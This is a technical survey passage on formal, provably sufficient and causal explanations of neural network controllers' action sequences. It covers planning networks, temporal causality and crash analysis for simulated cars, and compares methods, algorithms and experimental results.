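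For minimal explanations, the forward search took about 1 second on average on GridWorld, compared with 5 minutes for unrolling. On TurtleBot it still took almost 13 minutes, compared with 18 for unrolling. The number of network copies can't be the only cause of the long running time, because explaining the steps separately also uses one copy per query and took only a second. A likely reason is that the forward search frees far more features. Its TurtleBot explanations fix fewer than two of the nine features per step on average, while those joined from separate steps fix about six, so the verifier has a much larger space to rule out.

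This may also be why the backward search did so well on TurtleBot. It found minimum explanations in 267 seconds on average, while the forward search needed 764 seconds to find explanations that were only minimal. The two methods solved almost the same share of runs. Minimum explanations are harder to find in theory, but the backward search starts with queries in which nearly everything is fixed, and that seems to have mattered more on these controllers. On GridWorld, the forward search for minimal explanations was faster, at 1 second against 39, but its explanations were more than twice as large.

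### Which runs the averages cover

All of these times and sizes are averages over solved runs only, so the figures for a method that times out on the difficult runs look better than they should.

This matters most in the search for minimum explanations. The forward search solved 167 GridWorld runs, fewer than the 200 runs with one or two steps. The unrolled search solved 277, fewer than the 300 with three steps or fewer. Each solved fewer than 200 of the TurtleBot runs. Bassan and colleagues' breakdown by length confirms that unrolling fails as runs get longer, while the backward search still finds explanations. The backward search's average of 39 seconds therefore covers nearly all the GridWorld runs, including the long ones, while the 405 seconds for unrolling probably covers mostly short runs, so the real difference in speed must be larger than the table suggests.

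The results also don't fully support Bassan and colleagues' argument that the forward search is better than unrolling for minimum explanations because each of its queries is smaller. The forward search did slightly better on TurtleBot, but on GridWorld it solved fewer runs and took more than three times as long on those it solved. This is probably because it needed so many more queries that their smaller size didn't compensate. The forward search has to go through the subsets at each step, whereas the hitting-set algorithm that Bassan and colleagues ran on the unrolled network can skip most candidates.

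### An inconsistency in the GridWorld sizes

On GridWorld, the minimum explanations averaged 14 features with the unrolled search and 7 with the backward search. If both methods find exact minima under the same definition, their explanations must be the same size on every run that both solve.

The averages cover different runs, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap. The backward search solved all but three of the 931 runs, including at least 274 of the 277 that the unrolled search solved. If the difference in runs explained the unrolled search's average of 14, the minimum explanations for those 274 runs would average more than 13 features. The backward search's overall average could then be 7 only if the other 654 runs needed almost exactly five features each. That is implausible because five is the smallest size that any method found on GridWorld, and those 654 runs would include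 most of the long ones.

The extra contrastive sets that the backward search collects don't account for the gap either, because they can only make its explanations larger, and its explanations are the smaller ones.

The unrolled search for minimal explanations has a related problem. The largest explanation it returned contained all 112 features of a 14-step run, but a minimal explanation of such a run can contain at most 86. The target in GridWorld never moves, so an explanation that fixes its two coordinates at one step doesn't need them at the other 13. That leaves at most two target coordinates for the whole run, plus six other features at each step.

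The paper doesn't discuss either figure. Perhaps the unrolled GridWorld queries left out some of the transition rules. That would fit their minimal explanations, which average 33 features, almost the same as the 34 for separate steps. Or the tool may have kept a feature whenever the verifier failed to finish a query. On TurtleBot, the sizes from unrolling are close to those from the forward and backward searches, so the problem seems to be limited to GridWorld.

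The GridWorld results are good evidence that the backward search is fast and covers long runs, but they provide little information about how its explanations compare in size with the exact minima from unrolling. Bassan and colleagues published their code and controllers in July 2023, so someone could rerun the unrolled search to make that comparison.

### Where the exponential worst case remains

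The forward search needs one query per feature to find a minimal explanation, which is at most 112 queries for a 14-step GridWorld run and 72 for an eight-step TurtleBot run. The exponential growth comes from the on/off patterns of the ReLU nodes within each query. The forward search keeps the number of nodes per query constant as the run gets longer, but a larger controller still makes every query harder.

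It may be possible to save some time across queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a 2026 paper, points out that searching for a minimal explanation produces closely related queries on the same network, which differ only in the features they fix.

Minimum explanations add a second source of exponential growth, because in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of steps. At a single step, the backward search has at most 256 subsets to test in GridWorld and 512 in TurtleBot, which is manageable. But each dependent set can require a query for every subset of the features one step earlier, and each subset that succeeds may start another round one step before that.

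The queries can also grow. When the backward search frees features at an earlier step, the formula in the paper includes the controller's output at that step, because a different action there could lead to a different next state. The query then contains the network more than once, which brings back some of the extra computation that unrolling requires.

Bassan and colleagues acknowledge the exponential worst case and note that the number of rounds depends on how far back the dependencies reach. If the contrastive sets at a step depend only on the step before, the search stops there. In GridWorld, the search can go back much further. A target coordinate can't change at one step unless it changes at all of them, so a contrastive set that includes one at step 10 has to be traced back through all nine earlier steps. Skipping combinations that contain known contrastive sets removes many of the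 queries, and Bassan and colleagues report that this improved performance significantly, but the worst case is still exponential.

The last stage, computing a minimum hitting set, is also NP-hard, although modern solvers often handle it well. Any method that guarantees a minimum explanation probably can't avoid some growth of this kind, since finding one is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete for a single decision.

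## Second view: an explanation is a condition on the starting state

People usually ask a planning program for a plan before they carry any of it out. At that point they know only the starting state, so an explanation that cites a sensor reading from the sixth step can't help them decide whether to trust the plan. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) therefore lets an explanation fix features of the starting state only.

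Their argument also covers runs that are already over. Each decision after the first depends on a later state, but in the environments they study, the starting state and the actions determine every later state. If a fact at step 3 explains the third action, then either it was already true at the start or an earlier action made it true. That earlier action can be explained in the same way, so tracing the reasons back always ends at the starting state.

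### The definition

The setting is classical planning, in which a program is given the exact effects of each action and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A state assigns a value to each of finitely many variables, and a partial state assigns values to only some of them. A completion of a partial state is a full state that has the same values for those variables.

Each action has a precondition and an effect, both of which are partial states. The action is applicable in any state that matches its precondition. Applying it overwrites the variables in its effect and leaves the others unchanged. The controller chooses one applicable action in every state.

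Let z be a partial state taken from the observed starting state. It is an explanation of the actions a₁, …, aₙ if:

*for every state s: if s completes z, then the controller chooses a₁, …, aₙ when it starts in s.*

A starting-state explanation has the form (E₁, ∅, …, ∅) under the whole-run definition of Bassan and colleagues, so it also meets their definition as long as T is the planning model. The reverse isn't true, because the three-feature controller had two minimal explanations, ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}), and the starting-state definition allows only the first.

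One could explain a sequence with a logical formula that describes every starting state leading to it. Selvey and colleagues reject this because the formula could be too complicated to be useful. They want a short list of facts joined by "and". They look for a minimal list, from which no fact can be removed, rather than a minimum list, which is the shortest possible.

The action set also includes a goal action, which has no effect and is applicable only in goal states. The controller chooses this action exactly when it has reached the goal. An explanation of a sequence that ends with the goal action therefore proves that the controller takes the same actions and reaches the goal from every completion.

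### The toll-road example

Yvette is at home and wants to drive to a holiday destination on the far side of a toll road. She can pay cash at the gate or buy a weekly pass online, which is expensive unless she uses the road several times that week. It is a sunny Friday, and she has neither cash nor a pass. Her controller is a list of four rules, and she follows the first one that applies:

1. If she has passed the toll gate, has a pass or has cash, she drives toward the destination.
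2. Otherwise, if she isn't at the ATM, she drives there.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise, she buys a pass online.

The table shows the run, on the assumption that paying the toll uses up her cash.

| Step | Location | Cash | Pass | Weather | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | no | no | sunny | 2 | drive to the ATM |
| 2 | ATM | no | no | sunny | 3 | withdraw cash |
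| 3 | ATM | yes | no | sunny | 1 | drive to the toll gate |
| 4 | toll gate | yes | no | sunny | 1 | pay the toll |
| 5 | past the gate | no | no | sunny | 1 | drive to the destination |

"Friday" isn't part of the explanation. No rule mentions the day, so Yvette would take the same five actions on a Tuesday.

"No cash" and "no pass" both have to stay. If she had either one at the start, rule 1 would apply immediately and she would skip the ATM. "At home" stays as well, because if she started at the ATM, her first action would be to withdraw cash.

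"Sunny" does not affect the first action, since she would drive to the ATM in the rain too. But if it were raining, she would buy a pass there instead of withdrawing cash. No action changes the weather, so the second action is certain only if the explanation fixes the weather at the start. Yvette would probably not expect "sunny" to be one of the reasons.

The explanation is therefore {at home, no cash, no pass, sunny}. Changing any one of these four facts can alter the sequence, so every explanation must include all four. This set is the only minimal explanation, and so also the minimum one.

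Taken alone, the decision at step 3 to drive to the toll gate has the explanation {has cash}. But Yvette has cash at that point only because she withdrew it, so this condition traces back to the withdrawal. The explanation of the whole sequence already contains the reasons for the withdrawal, so step 3 adds nothing to it.

Other starting states can have several minimal explanations. If Yvette starts with both a pass and cash, either one is enough to explain why she drives straight to the toll gate.

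### Theorem 1: one test per action

Testing a candidate directly would mean unrolling the controller. Theorem 1 replaces that large test with n tests of single decisions.

The idea is to push the partial state forward through the actions. Start with z₁ = z. To get z₂, take z₁ and overwrite it with the effect of a₁. Variables in the effect get their new values, even if z₁ left them open, and all the others stay as they were. Then get z₃ from z₂ and a₂ in the same way, and so on. Planning researchers call this operation progression. The theorem states:

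*z explains a₁, …, aₙ exactly when zᵢ explains aᵢ as a single decision, for every i from 1 to n.*

Suppose we leave "sunny" out of Yvette's explanation. Then z₁ is {at home, no cash, no pass}, which explains the drive to the ATM. Pushing it forward gives z₂ = {at the ATM, no cash, no pass}. This doesn't explain the withdrawal, because one of its completions has rain. The theorem then implies that z₁ doesn't explain the sequence.

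To prove that the single tests are enough, suppose every zᵢ explains aᵢ. If the controller starts in any completion of z₁, it chooses a₁. This action overwrites the same variables in the full state as in the partial state, so the new state completes z₂. The controller therefore chooses a₂, and the argument repeats up to aₙ.

The other direction is less obvious. Suppose z explains the whole sequence. The proof shows that every completion of z₂ occurs in some run from z, so z₂ explains a₂ in every completion.

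For any completion t of z₂, we can construct a state s that comes just before it. s has the values in z, and it has t's values for the variables that z leaves open and a₁ doesn't change. Any variable that z leaves open and a₁ overwrites can have any value in s. The controller chooses a₁ in s because s completes z, and the result is t. So t occurs in a run from a completion of z, and the controller must choose a₂ there. The same construction works at each later step.

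The completions of a partial state therefore lead to all the completions of its successor and to no other states. This depends on every action having the same effect wherever it is applicable. Several completions can lead to the same state, because an action can erase a difference between them.

Any partial state that passes the single tests is a correct explanation, because the tests are sufficient. They are also necessary, so every correct explanation passes them, and a search that uses them can find a minimal one.

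The theorem also sets a minimum size for explanations. The controller chooses only applicable actions, so a partial state that explains an action must contain that action's whole precondition. If the partial state left a precondition variable open, some completion would give that variable a value that makes the action inapplicable. An explanation of a sequence therefore contains every fact that the actions need from the starting state, plus whatever else influenced the controller.

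### Algorithm 1

Selvey and colleagues turn the theorem into a version of greedy deletion:

1. Run the controller and record its states and actions. Set z₁ to the full starting state and push it forward to get z₂, …, zₙ.
2. Choose a variable x and remove it from z₁. Ask a solver whether z₁ still explains a₁.
3. If it does, remove x from z₂ and test a₂, then continue in the same way through the later steps.
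4. If a test fails, put x back in every partial state and go on to the next variable.
5. If aᵢ passes its test and its effect sets x, stop early and leave x out of the explanation.

The early stop is safe because once aᵢ has set x, the later partial states are the same with or without the starting value of x. If Yvette's controller always began by driving to the ATM, wherever she was, "at home" would need just one test, because the drive sets her location.

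For the toll road, which has five variables, the algorithm makes ten solver calls. "Friday" takes five, one for each action. "Sunny" takes two, because it passes the test for the drive and fails the test for the withdrawal. "No cash", "no pass" and "at home" take one each, because they fail at the first action.

With n actions and m variables, this takes at most n × m calls, which would be 25 here. That is up to n times as many as greedy deletion needs on an unrolled controller, but each call contains only one copy of the network, so the extra calls are usually worthwhile.

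Forward deletion, the third method of Bassan and colleagues, has the same advantage, but its queries must also include the earlier states because the transition relation in their setting can allow several next states. In classical planning, a partial state summarizes the whole history, so each call is an ordinary single-decision test.

### Runs that never reach the goal

A controller can also fail to reach its goal. If the system is deterministic and has finitely many states, a run that never reaches the goal must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever. Selvey and colleagues state that an explanation of the first L × |S| actions explains the whole infinite sequence, where L is the length of the loop and |S| is the number of states.

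Twenty yes/no variables give 1,048,576 states, so under this bound even a loop of two actions would require an explanation of more than two million steps. The paper notes that better bounds may be possible. Theorem 1 leads to a much better one, because it is enough to explain the actions until the run first returns to an earlier state.

To see why, suppose that zᵢ explains aᵢ on the first lap of the loop. One lap later, the run is in the same state, and the pushed-forward partial state contains at least the same facts, because pushing forward never removes a variable. Adding facts to an explanation can't make it fail, so the new partial state still explains the same action, on this lap and every later one.

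### Encoding a planning network for a solver

Algorithm 1 works with any controller for which a solver can run the single-decision test. Selvey and colleagues used Action Schema Networks, a type of neural network that Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues describe in detail in *ASNets* (2019). An ASNet learns by imitating an ordinary planner on a few small problems and can then choose actions in much larger problems of the same kind.

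The network's structure follows the planning problem. The network alternates between action layers, with one small module per action, and proposition layers, with one per proposition (a fact that can be true or false). An action's module connects to a proposition's module in a neighboring layer only if the proposition appears in the action's precondition or effect. All modules for the same type of action share weights, so weights learned on problems with three blocks also work on problems with ten.

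In the first layer, each action module receives three kinds of input: whether each related proposition is true now, whether the goal requires it, and whether the action is applicable. The last layer gives every action a score, and the controller chooses the applicable action with the highest score.

Selvey and colleagues translate this into a mixed-integer program, a set of constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every proposition p gets a variable S_p, which is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. Every action a gets a variable E_a, which is 1 if a is applicable. Two kinds of constraint connect them:

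*E_a ≤ S_p for every p in the precondition of a*

*E_a ≥ 1 − (number of preconditions) + (sum of S_p over the preconditions)*

If an action has two preconditions and both are true, the second constraint requires E_a to be at least 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. If one is false, the first constraint requires E_a to be 0.

The weighted sums inside the modules are already linear, but the activation function is not. It leaves a positive input x unchanged and turns a negative one into eˣ − 1. The encoding splits each input into a positive and a negative part and uses a whole-number variable to record which one applies. The solver, Gurobi, approximates the exponential with straight segments. Further constraints make the program select exactly one action, which must be applicable and have the highest score.

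The program then serves as a verifier. To test whether z explains action a, the propositions in z are fixed, the goal is added and the program is forbidden from selecting a, so any solution is a counterexample.

Ties complicate this. A robot that has to carry several identical balls may give the same score to picking up each one, and the controller breaks the tie using a fixed order of actions. Without that order, the solver could select a different ball and return a counterexample that the controller would never produce. So Selvey and colleagues add constraints that allow an action to be chosen only if no earlier action in the order has the same top score.

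These constraints slow the solver down a great deal, so the method uses them only when necessary. It first runs the test without them. If there is no solution, the answer is already certain. If the action selected in the solution scores strictly higher than *a*, the counterexample is genuine. The method repeats the test with the constraints only if the selected action is tied with *a*.

### The experiments

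Selvey and colleagues tested four standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, the controller rearranges stacks of blocks. In Gripper, a robot carries balls from one room to another. The n-Puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle, here with three tiles on a 2-by-2 grid. In Parking, the controller rearranges cars along curbs. They trained the networks with a penalty that pushes many weights close to zero, which let them remove the modules that no longer mattered. They allowed three hours to compute each explanation, or four for Gripper.

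| Domain | Problems | Controller reached the goal | Explained, of those | Actions per run | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–10 blocks | 90 | 71% | all | 2–26 | 17–2,176 |
| Gripper, 1–15 balls | 15 | all | 93% | 3–41 | 16–1,442 |
| n-Puzzle, 3 tiles | 11 | all | all | 1–6 | not given |
| Parking, 2 cars | 22 | 55% | all | 1–6 | not given |

The percentages mean that the controllers reached the goal in about 102 of the 138 problems, and Algorithm 1 explained all of those runs except one, in Gripper with 15 balls. But Selvey and colleagues left out every run that failed to reach the goal within 150 steps, even though their definition covers such runs. Someone debugging a controller would most want explanations of those failed runs.

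They also excluded eight Blocksworld problems and two Parking problems because a solver call had violated a constraint by more than 0.5, which is a generous tolerance when many of the program's variables can only be 0 or 1. Given this tolerance and the approximated exponential, these explanations are only as reliable as Gurobi's arithmetic, and so somewhat weaker than a proof about the exact network.

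#### Size of the explanations

The explanations were smaller than the input in all four domains. In Gripper, they contained a quarter of the propositions for every number of balls except 1, 2 and 14. These explanations fix which room each ball and Robby are in. For b balls, that takes b + 1 propositions, a quarter of the 4b + 4 in the standard version of Gripper.

The fraction can make an explanation look more selective than it is. In the n-Puzzle, much of the input lists which grid positions are next to each other. These facts never change and don't appear in explanations, so they lower the fraction without making the explanation easier to read. Something similar happens in Blocksworld, where many propositions stay false throughout the run and don't matter.

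#### Running time

Selvey and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with greedy deletion on the unrolled controller. Greedy deletion was 5 to 10 times slower. It solved the n-Puzzle and Parking problems, where no run has more than six actions, but not Gripper problems with more than four balls or the largest Blocksworld problems.

Algorithm 1 spent most of its running time on solver calls, and that time depended more on how hard each call was than on how many there were. Blocksworld needed more calls than Gripper because its propositions tended to pass the tests for many actions before the algorithm removed them or put them back, but it scaled better because each call was easier. Gripper's calls took longer mainly because so many involved ties. Among the problems with one to nine balls, only those with an odd number needed the tie-breaking constraints, and they took visibly longer to run.

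The calls also became harder as an explanation shrank, which supports the likely reason forward deletion was slow on TurtleBot. Counterexamples are easier to find when more propositions are free, but after finding one, the algorithm puts back the proposition it just freed, so it never benefits from the easier calls.

Network size was a firm limit. For larger n-Puzzle and Parking problems, Selvey and colleagues couldn't train a pruned network that reached the goal, and the ordinary ASNets that reached it were too large for the solver.

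#### Deletion order

Greedy deletion can return different explanations depending on the order in which it tries the variables, so they compared two opposite orders. They ranked the variables by sensitivity, which measures how close a change to a variable comes to making the controller choose another action. They adapted this measure from work on image classifiers and from *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which uses formal explanations of single decisions to help prove that a controller never enters an unsafe state.

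Whether the algorithm removed the least sensitive variables first or last made only a modest difference to explanation size and running time, except in Parking. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only two orders. Selvey and colleagues attribute the quarter-size Gripper explanations to the algorithm making the best choices about what to remove, which suggests other choices would have produced larger explanations.

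### Where the theorem fails

#### Conditional effects

Suppose Yvette's clothes are dry when she sets out for the ATM, and driving there leaves them wet if it is raining. If the explanation leaves the weather open, her clothes are wet after the drive in some completions and dry in others. A partial state can record the clothes as wet, dry or open, but it can't record that they are wet if and only if it is raining.

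Leaving both variables open would allow states that can't occur, such as wet clothes on a sunny day. If the controller behaved differently in such a state, the test would fail, and the algorithm would keep a fact it could have dropped. The explanation would still be correct but might not be minimal.

Working backward leads to the same difficulty. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) gives a formula for regression, which finds the weakest condition that must hold before an action for a fact to be true afterward. For a fact f and an action a, the condition is:

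*Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a))*

Here Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) is the condition under which a makes f false. For the clothes to be wet after the drive, the formula gives "it is raining or the clothes are already wet". A partial state can't express that "or". If effects are unconditional, each Γ term is either true or false, and the formula reduces to "always", "never" or f itself.

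Unrolling still works with conditional effects, because it passes full states from one step to the next. Selvey and colleagues leave a more efficient treatment to future work.

#### Constraints on possible states

Yu and colleagues computed shorter explanations for classifiers by using constraints on which values can occur together. When the solver receives these constraints, greedy deletion still finds minimal explanations of single decisions. Selvey and colleagues note that it also finds minimal explanations of action sequences if the controller is unrolled. With Algorithm 1, the explanation may no longer be minimal.

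The problem is that a constraint can still affect the state after it stops applying. Suppose that while Yvette is at home, her phone and her watch are either both charged or both flat, but elsewhere they can differ. When she arrives at the ATM, they must still match, because the drive doesn't change them. But the pushed-forward partial state records only that she is at the ATM, where the constraint doesn't require a match. The solver will therefore also check the case of a charged phone and a flat watch, which can't occur in this run.

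The Gripper explanations probably depend on constraints of this kind already. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, so by Theorem 1 the explanation should include the state of the grippers. Selvey and colleagues report that the grippers' state becomes irrelevant once the positions of the balls are fixed. That makes sense only if the solver uses a constraint between variables, namely that a gripper with no ball in it must be free. If so, these explanations may not be minimal in the sense that the theorem guarantees.

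Planning languages can also express such connections as axioms, rules that derive some variables from others. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) defines progression for partial states with axioms by applying the axioms repeatedly after each action until nothing changes. But if a partial state doesn't establish an axiom's condition, the derived variable counts as false. That convention doesn't suit explanations. Suppose an axiom makes "can use the toll road" true if Yvette has cash or a pass. If she has no pass and the partial state doesn't specify whether she has cash, the derived variable counts as false, although it is true in every completion where she has cash.

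#### Chance

If an action can have several outcomes, the starting state no longer determines the run. Selvey and colleagues suggest explaining a finite tree of possible actions instead of a single sequence, with a separate partial state and separate tests on each branch. The tree can grow quickly because ten actions with two outcomes each can produce 1,024 branches.

A controller that chooses actions at random would also need a different test. Its decision in each state is a set of probabilities, so the solver would have to prove that every completion of the partial state gives the same probabilities.

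#### An unknown environment

The theorem also requires a symbolic model of what each action does. Selvey and colleagues propose extending the approach to neural network models trained on data. They don't describe how to propagate a partial state through such a model, and doing so would probably be at least as hard as it is with conditional effects, since a learned model can make the result of an action depend on any variable.

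### Follow-up work

None of these extensions seems to have appeared in print by late 2026. The European Union funded the research through a project called TUPLES. The project's final report is on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, and the only paper it lists on abductive explanations of neural policies is the 2023 one. The publication list in CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations* runs to 2025 and includes no follow-up to it, although the project also produced a report and software on explaining learned policies.

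Related research has mostly answered different questions. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) also computes exact explanations for controllers whose states consist of separate variables. For a given action, it finds the connected region of states around the observed one in which the controller would choose the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would alter the choice. But it explains one action at a time, so it doesn't have to compute which states could follow.

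*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers explain plans. It covers comparisons with alternative plans, simplified models and ways of correcting a user's misunderstanding of the task, but not provable conditions for a neural controller's actions. It also describes causal links, which show how one action in a plan makes a later one possible. Yvette's starting-state explanation proves that she will withdraw cash, but it doesn't include the causal link showing that she needs the cash for the toll.

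## Third view: an explanation must identify causes

A set of facts can guarantee an outcome without causing it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. "Billy threw" is a sufficient explanation of the broken bottle, because given his throw, the bottle would have broken whatever Suzy did, even though his rock didn't break it. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, use this well-known example to separate sufficiency from causation. On the causal view, an explanation must also show that the outcome would have been different without the cause.

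The simplest version of this requirement is the but-for test, under which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where the test gives the wrong answer. In the first, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In the second, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest where one match is enough to start a fire, so neither is a but-for cause. Actual causality, a theory developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, gives the right answer in both cases. It allows several things to be changed at once, so the two matches together are a cause of the fire. It also allows some facts to be held at their actual values. If Billy's rock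 still never hits the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

The three-feature controller has the same problem as the forest. In state (1,1,1), {x3} forces c1, but changing x3 alone doesn't change the action. For a single decision with independent features, the actual causes are the minimal contrastive sets, which here are {x1,x3} and {x2,x3}. A system that runs indefinitely needs a new definition of actual cause.

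### Causes as properties of a trace

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues defined temporal causality in 2022. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues generalized the definition in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024). A trace is an infinite sequence listing a system's yes/no inputs and outputs at every step. A property is a set of traces, such as all those in which x is on at some step. The cause and the effect are both properties, and the cause may mention only inputs.

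The definition ranks alternative traces by their similarity to the observed trace. Trace A is at least as close as trace B if every input change in A also occurs in B at the same step. Changing x only at step 1 is therefore closer than changing x at steps 1 and 2, but neither closer nor farther than changing y at step 1.

A property C is a cause of an effect E on the observed trace if it meets three conditions:

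1. **Satisfaction:** every trace that the system can produce from the observed inputs has both C and E.
2. **Counterfactual condition:** for every input sequence outside C, there is one at least as close to the observed trace that is also outside C and with which the system can avoid E.
3. **Minimality:** no narrower property meets the other two conditions.

Coenen and colleagues had required the *closest* traces outside C to avoid the effect, but a closest trace doesn't always exist. Suppose x is always on, and the candidate cause is "x is on infinitely often". In any trace outside this property, x goes off for good at some step, and a trace where it goes off one step later is always closer. With no closest trace to check, the original condition holds trivially, so earlier work added constraints to the similarity ranking to rule such cases out. The 2024 wording makes those constraints unnecessary.

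### A worked trace

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a small system that has inputs x and y and an output e. The output is on at some step exactly when y is on at the first step or x is on at at least one step. In the observed trace, x and e are on at every step and y is never on. The effect to explain is that e is on at some step.

| Candidate cause | Counterfactual condition | Minimality |
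|---|---|---|
| y at the first step, or x at some step | holds | fails, because "x at some step" is narrower and also works |
| x at every step | fails, because e still appears if x is off only at the first step | not relevant |
| x at some step | holds | holds |

The last candidate is the cause. In the closest trace where x is never on, there are no inputs at all, and e never appears. In another trace, x is never on but y is on at the first step, and e does appear. That trace doesn't count against the candidate because it also changes y, which makes it farther away.

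### How a cause relates to sufficient sets

In this example, the cause can be built from sufficient sets. Having x on at any single step is enough to make e appear at some point, so each step gives a one-feature explanation. Joining all these explanations with "or" gives "x at some step", which is the cause.

This isn't a coincidence. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that an input sequence belongs to the cause exactly when every system trace at least as close to the observed one has the effect. Those traces are the ones that keep every input the sequence left unchanged. A sequence therefore belongs to the cause exactly when the inputs it shares with the observed trace form a sufficient set. (This holds for the basic definition. An optional version also lets the analysis reset some outputs to their observed values, as in the bottle example.)

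For the three-feature controller in state (1,1,1), the cause of c1 is "x3 is 1, or x1 and x2 are both 1". The explanation {x3} fails the counterfactual condition because the controller still chooses c1 at (1,1,0), the closest input with x3 = 0.

A sufficient set gives one way in which the observed inputs were enough for the output, while a cause covers every such way and so can be much longer. For the Republican in the voting example of Shih and colleagues, the cause would be all 30 minimal explanations joined by "or".

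### Computing a cause

Before 2024, a program could check a proposed cause, but it could find one reliably only for effects limited to a fixed number of steps. Finkbeiner and colleagues gave the first complete algorithm for finding causes of the much larger class of effects that a Büchi automaton can describe. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The algorithm requires an observed trace with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

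The algorithm first computes the complement of the cause. It builds an automaton for traces without the effect and combines it with the system and the similarity ranking. The resulting automaton accepts every input sequence that is at least as far from the observed trace as some trace without the effect. Complementing this automaton gives the cause. There is at most one cause, and there is none only if the system could have avoided the effect with exactly the observed inputs.

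The tool CORP computed causes for arbiters, which are systems that grant several clients access to a shared resource. For a fair arbiter with 11 states, it took 0.16 seconds to find why client 0 received access infinitely often. With 46 states, it took 33 seconds and produced an automaton with 214 states, even though the cause was simply that client 0 made requests infinitely often. These runs used the simpler similarity ranking. With the older ranking, the 46-state case exceeded the 60-second limit, and so did a four-state arbiter that CORP solved in 0.11 seconds with the simpler one.

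One set of tests did involve a neural network, but only indirectly. The network had designed circuits from written specifications, and some were wrong. CORP found the causes of their failures by analyzing the circuits, without examining the network.

In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) asked whether a cause is always the same type of property as its effect.

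| Type of effect | Example | Is the cause always of the same type? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | o never appears | yes |
| Guarantee | o appears at some step | yes |
| Recurrence | o appears infinitely often | yes |
| Persistence | o stays on from some step onward | no |
| Obligation | a combination of safety and guarantee properties | no |

Their counterexample for the last two rows has a single input, a, which is always on in the observed trace. The effect is "a is always on, or at some step a is off and then comes back on". A trace lacks this effect only if a is never on, or goes off once and stays off. For any trace in which a eventually stays off, some trace at least as close to the observed one keeps a on until that point and off afterward, so it lacks the effect. The cause must therefore exclude every trace in which a eventually stays off, which leaves "a is on infinitely often". This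 is a recurrence property, although the effect is an obligation.

Carelli and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the automaton for a cause grows exponentially with the number of system states and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect, even for safety effects. No algorithm can avoid this growth, because the bound applies to the size of the automaton itself.

### Why these methods don't apply directly to neural controllers

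Temporal causality needs a finite-state model of the whole system, and its algorithms were not designed for neural networks. TurtleBot's distance readings are continuous, so a finite-state model of it is possible only if someone rounds them. GridWorld's features are discrete, but two positions on a 10-by-10 grid and four sensors with three possible readings each already allow 810,000 combinations, while the largest systems in the CORP tests had 1,000 states.

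For short runs, it may be possible to describe the cause without automata. By the duality, a complete list of the minimal contrastive sets determines every sufficient set, so it also describes the cause. The backward search of Bassan and colleagues already collects contrastive sets from a neural controller, although some of the sets it collects aren't contrastive for the run as a whole. None of the papers on temporal causality describes causes this way.

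### Which obstacles made the car crash

Another line of research uses simulations instead of proofs. Elimelech and colleagues applied actual causality to a simulated car whose neural controller steers it along a track with obstacles. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues extended this approach in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026). They treat the controller as a black box, running it without looking at its weights. Their explanations consist of obstacles in the scene, not features of the controller's input at particular steps.

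They define two kinds of explanation for a crash:

- A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the other obstacles are gone.
- A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so {1,3} is a necessary explanation, even though those two obstacles can't reproduce the crash by themselves.

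"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in the literature on formal explanations. The definition covers only one scene, with every other obstacle removed. Adding one of them back could change the car's path and prevent the crash. With three of 19 obstacles fixed, a guarantee over the original obstacles alone would have to cover 2^16, or 65,536, scenes. The definition of "necessary" is also easy to meet, because an outcome counts as different if the car hits another obstacle instead.

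To find a necessary explanation, the algorithm runs the scene with 50 random changes to the obstacles that the car observed. It keeps the smallest sets of changes that altered the outcome and gives each obstacle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set containing it. It then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and searches within the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also changes the outcome. Poor scores make the search slower but can't make the answer wrong, provided removing all the obstacles would prevent the crash.

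In the experiments, the obstacle that the car hit had to stay in place, since removing it would be a trivial answer. This requires the stronger assumption that the car would have missed this obstacle if it had been the only one on the track.

The researchers tested 1,500 crashes, 100 on each of 15 tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. Twelve of the tracks were in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and three were in MetaDrive, a more detailed one. They compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search that tries small sets first. The algorithm needed fewer simulations on every track and for every number of obstacles, but the savings varied widely. With 19 obstacles, it needed 161 simulations on one LiteRacer track, compared with 402 for the exhaustive search, but 324 compared with 340 on MetaDrive's curved track.

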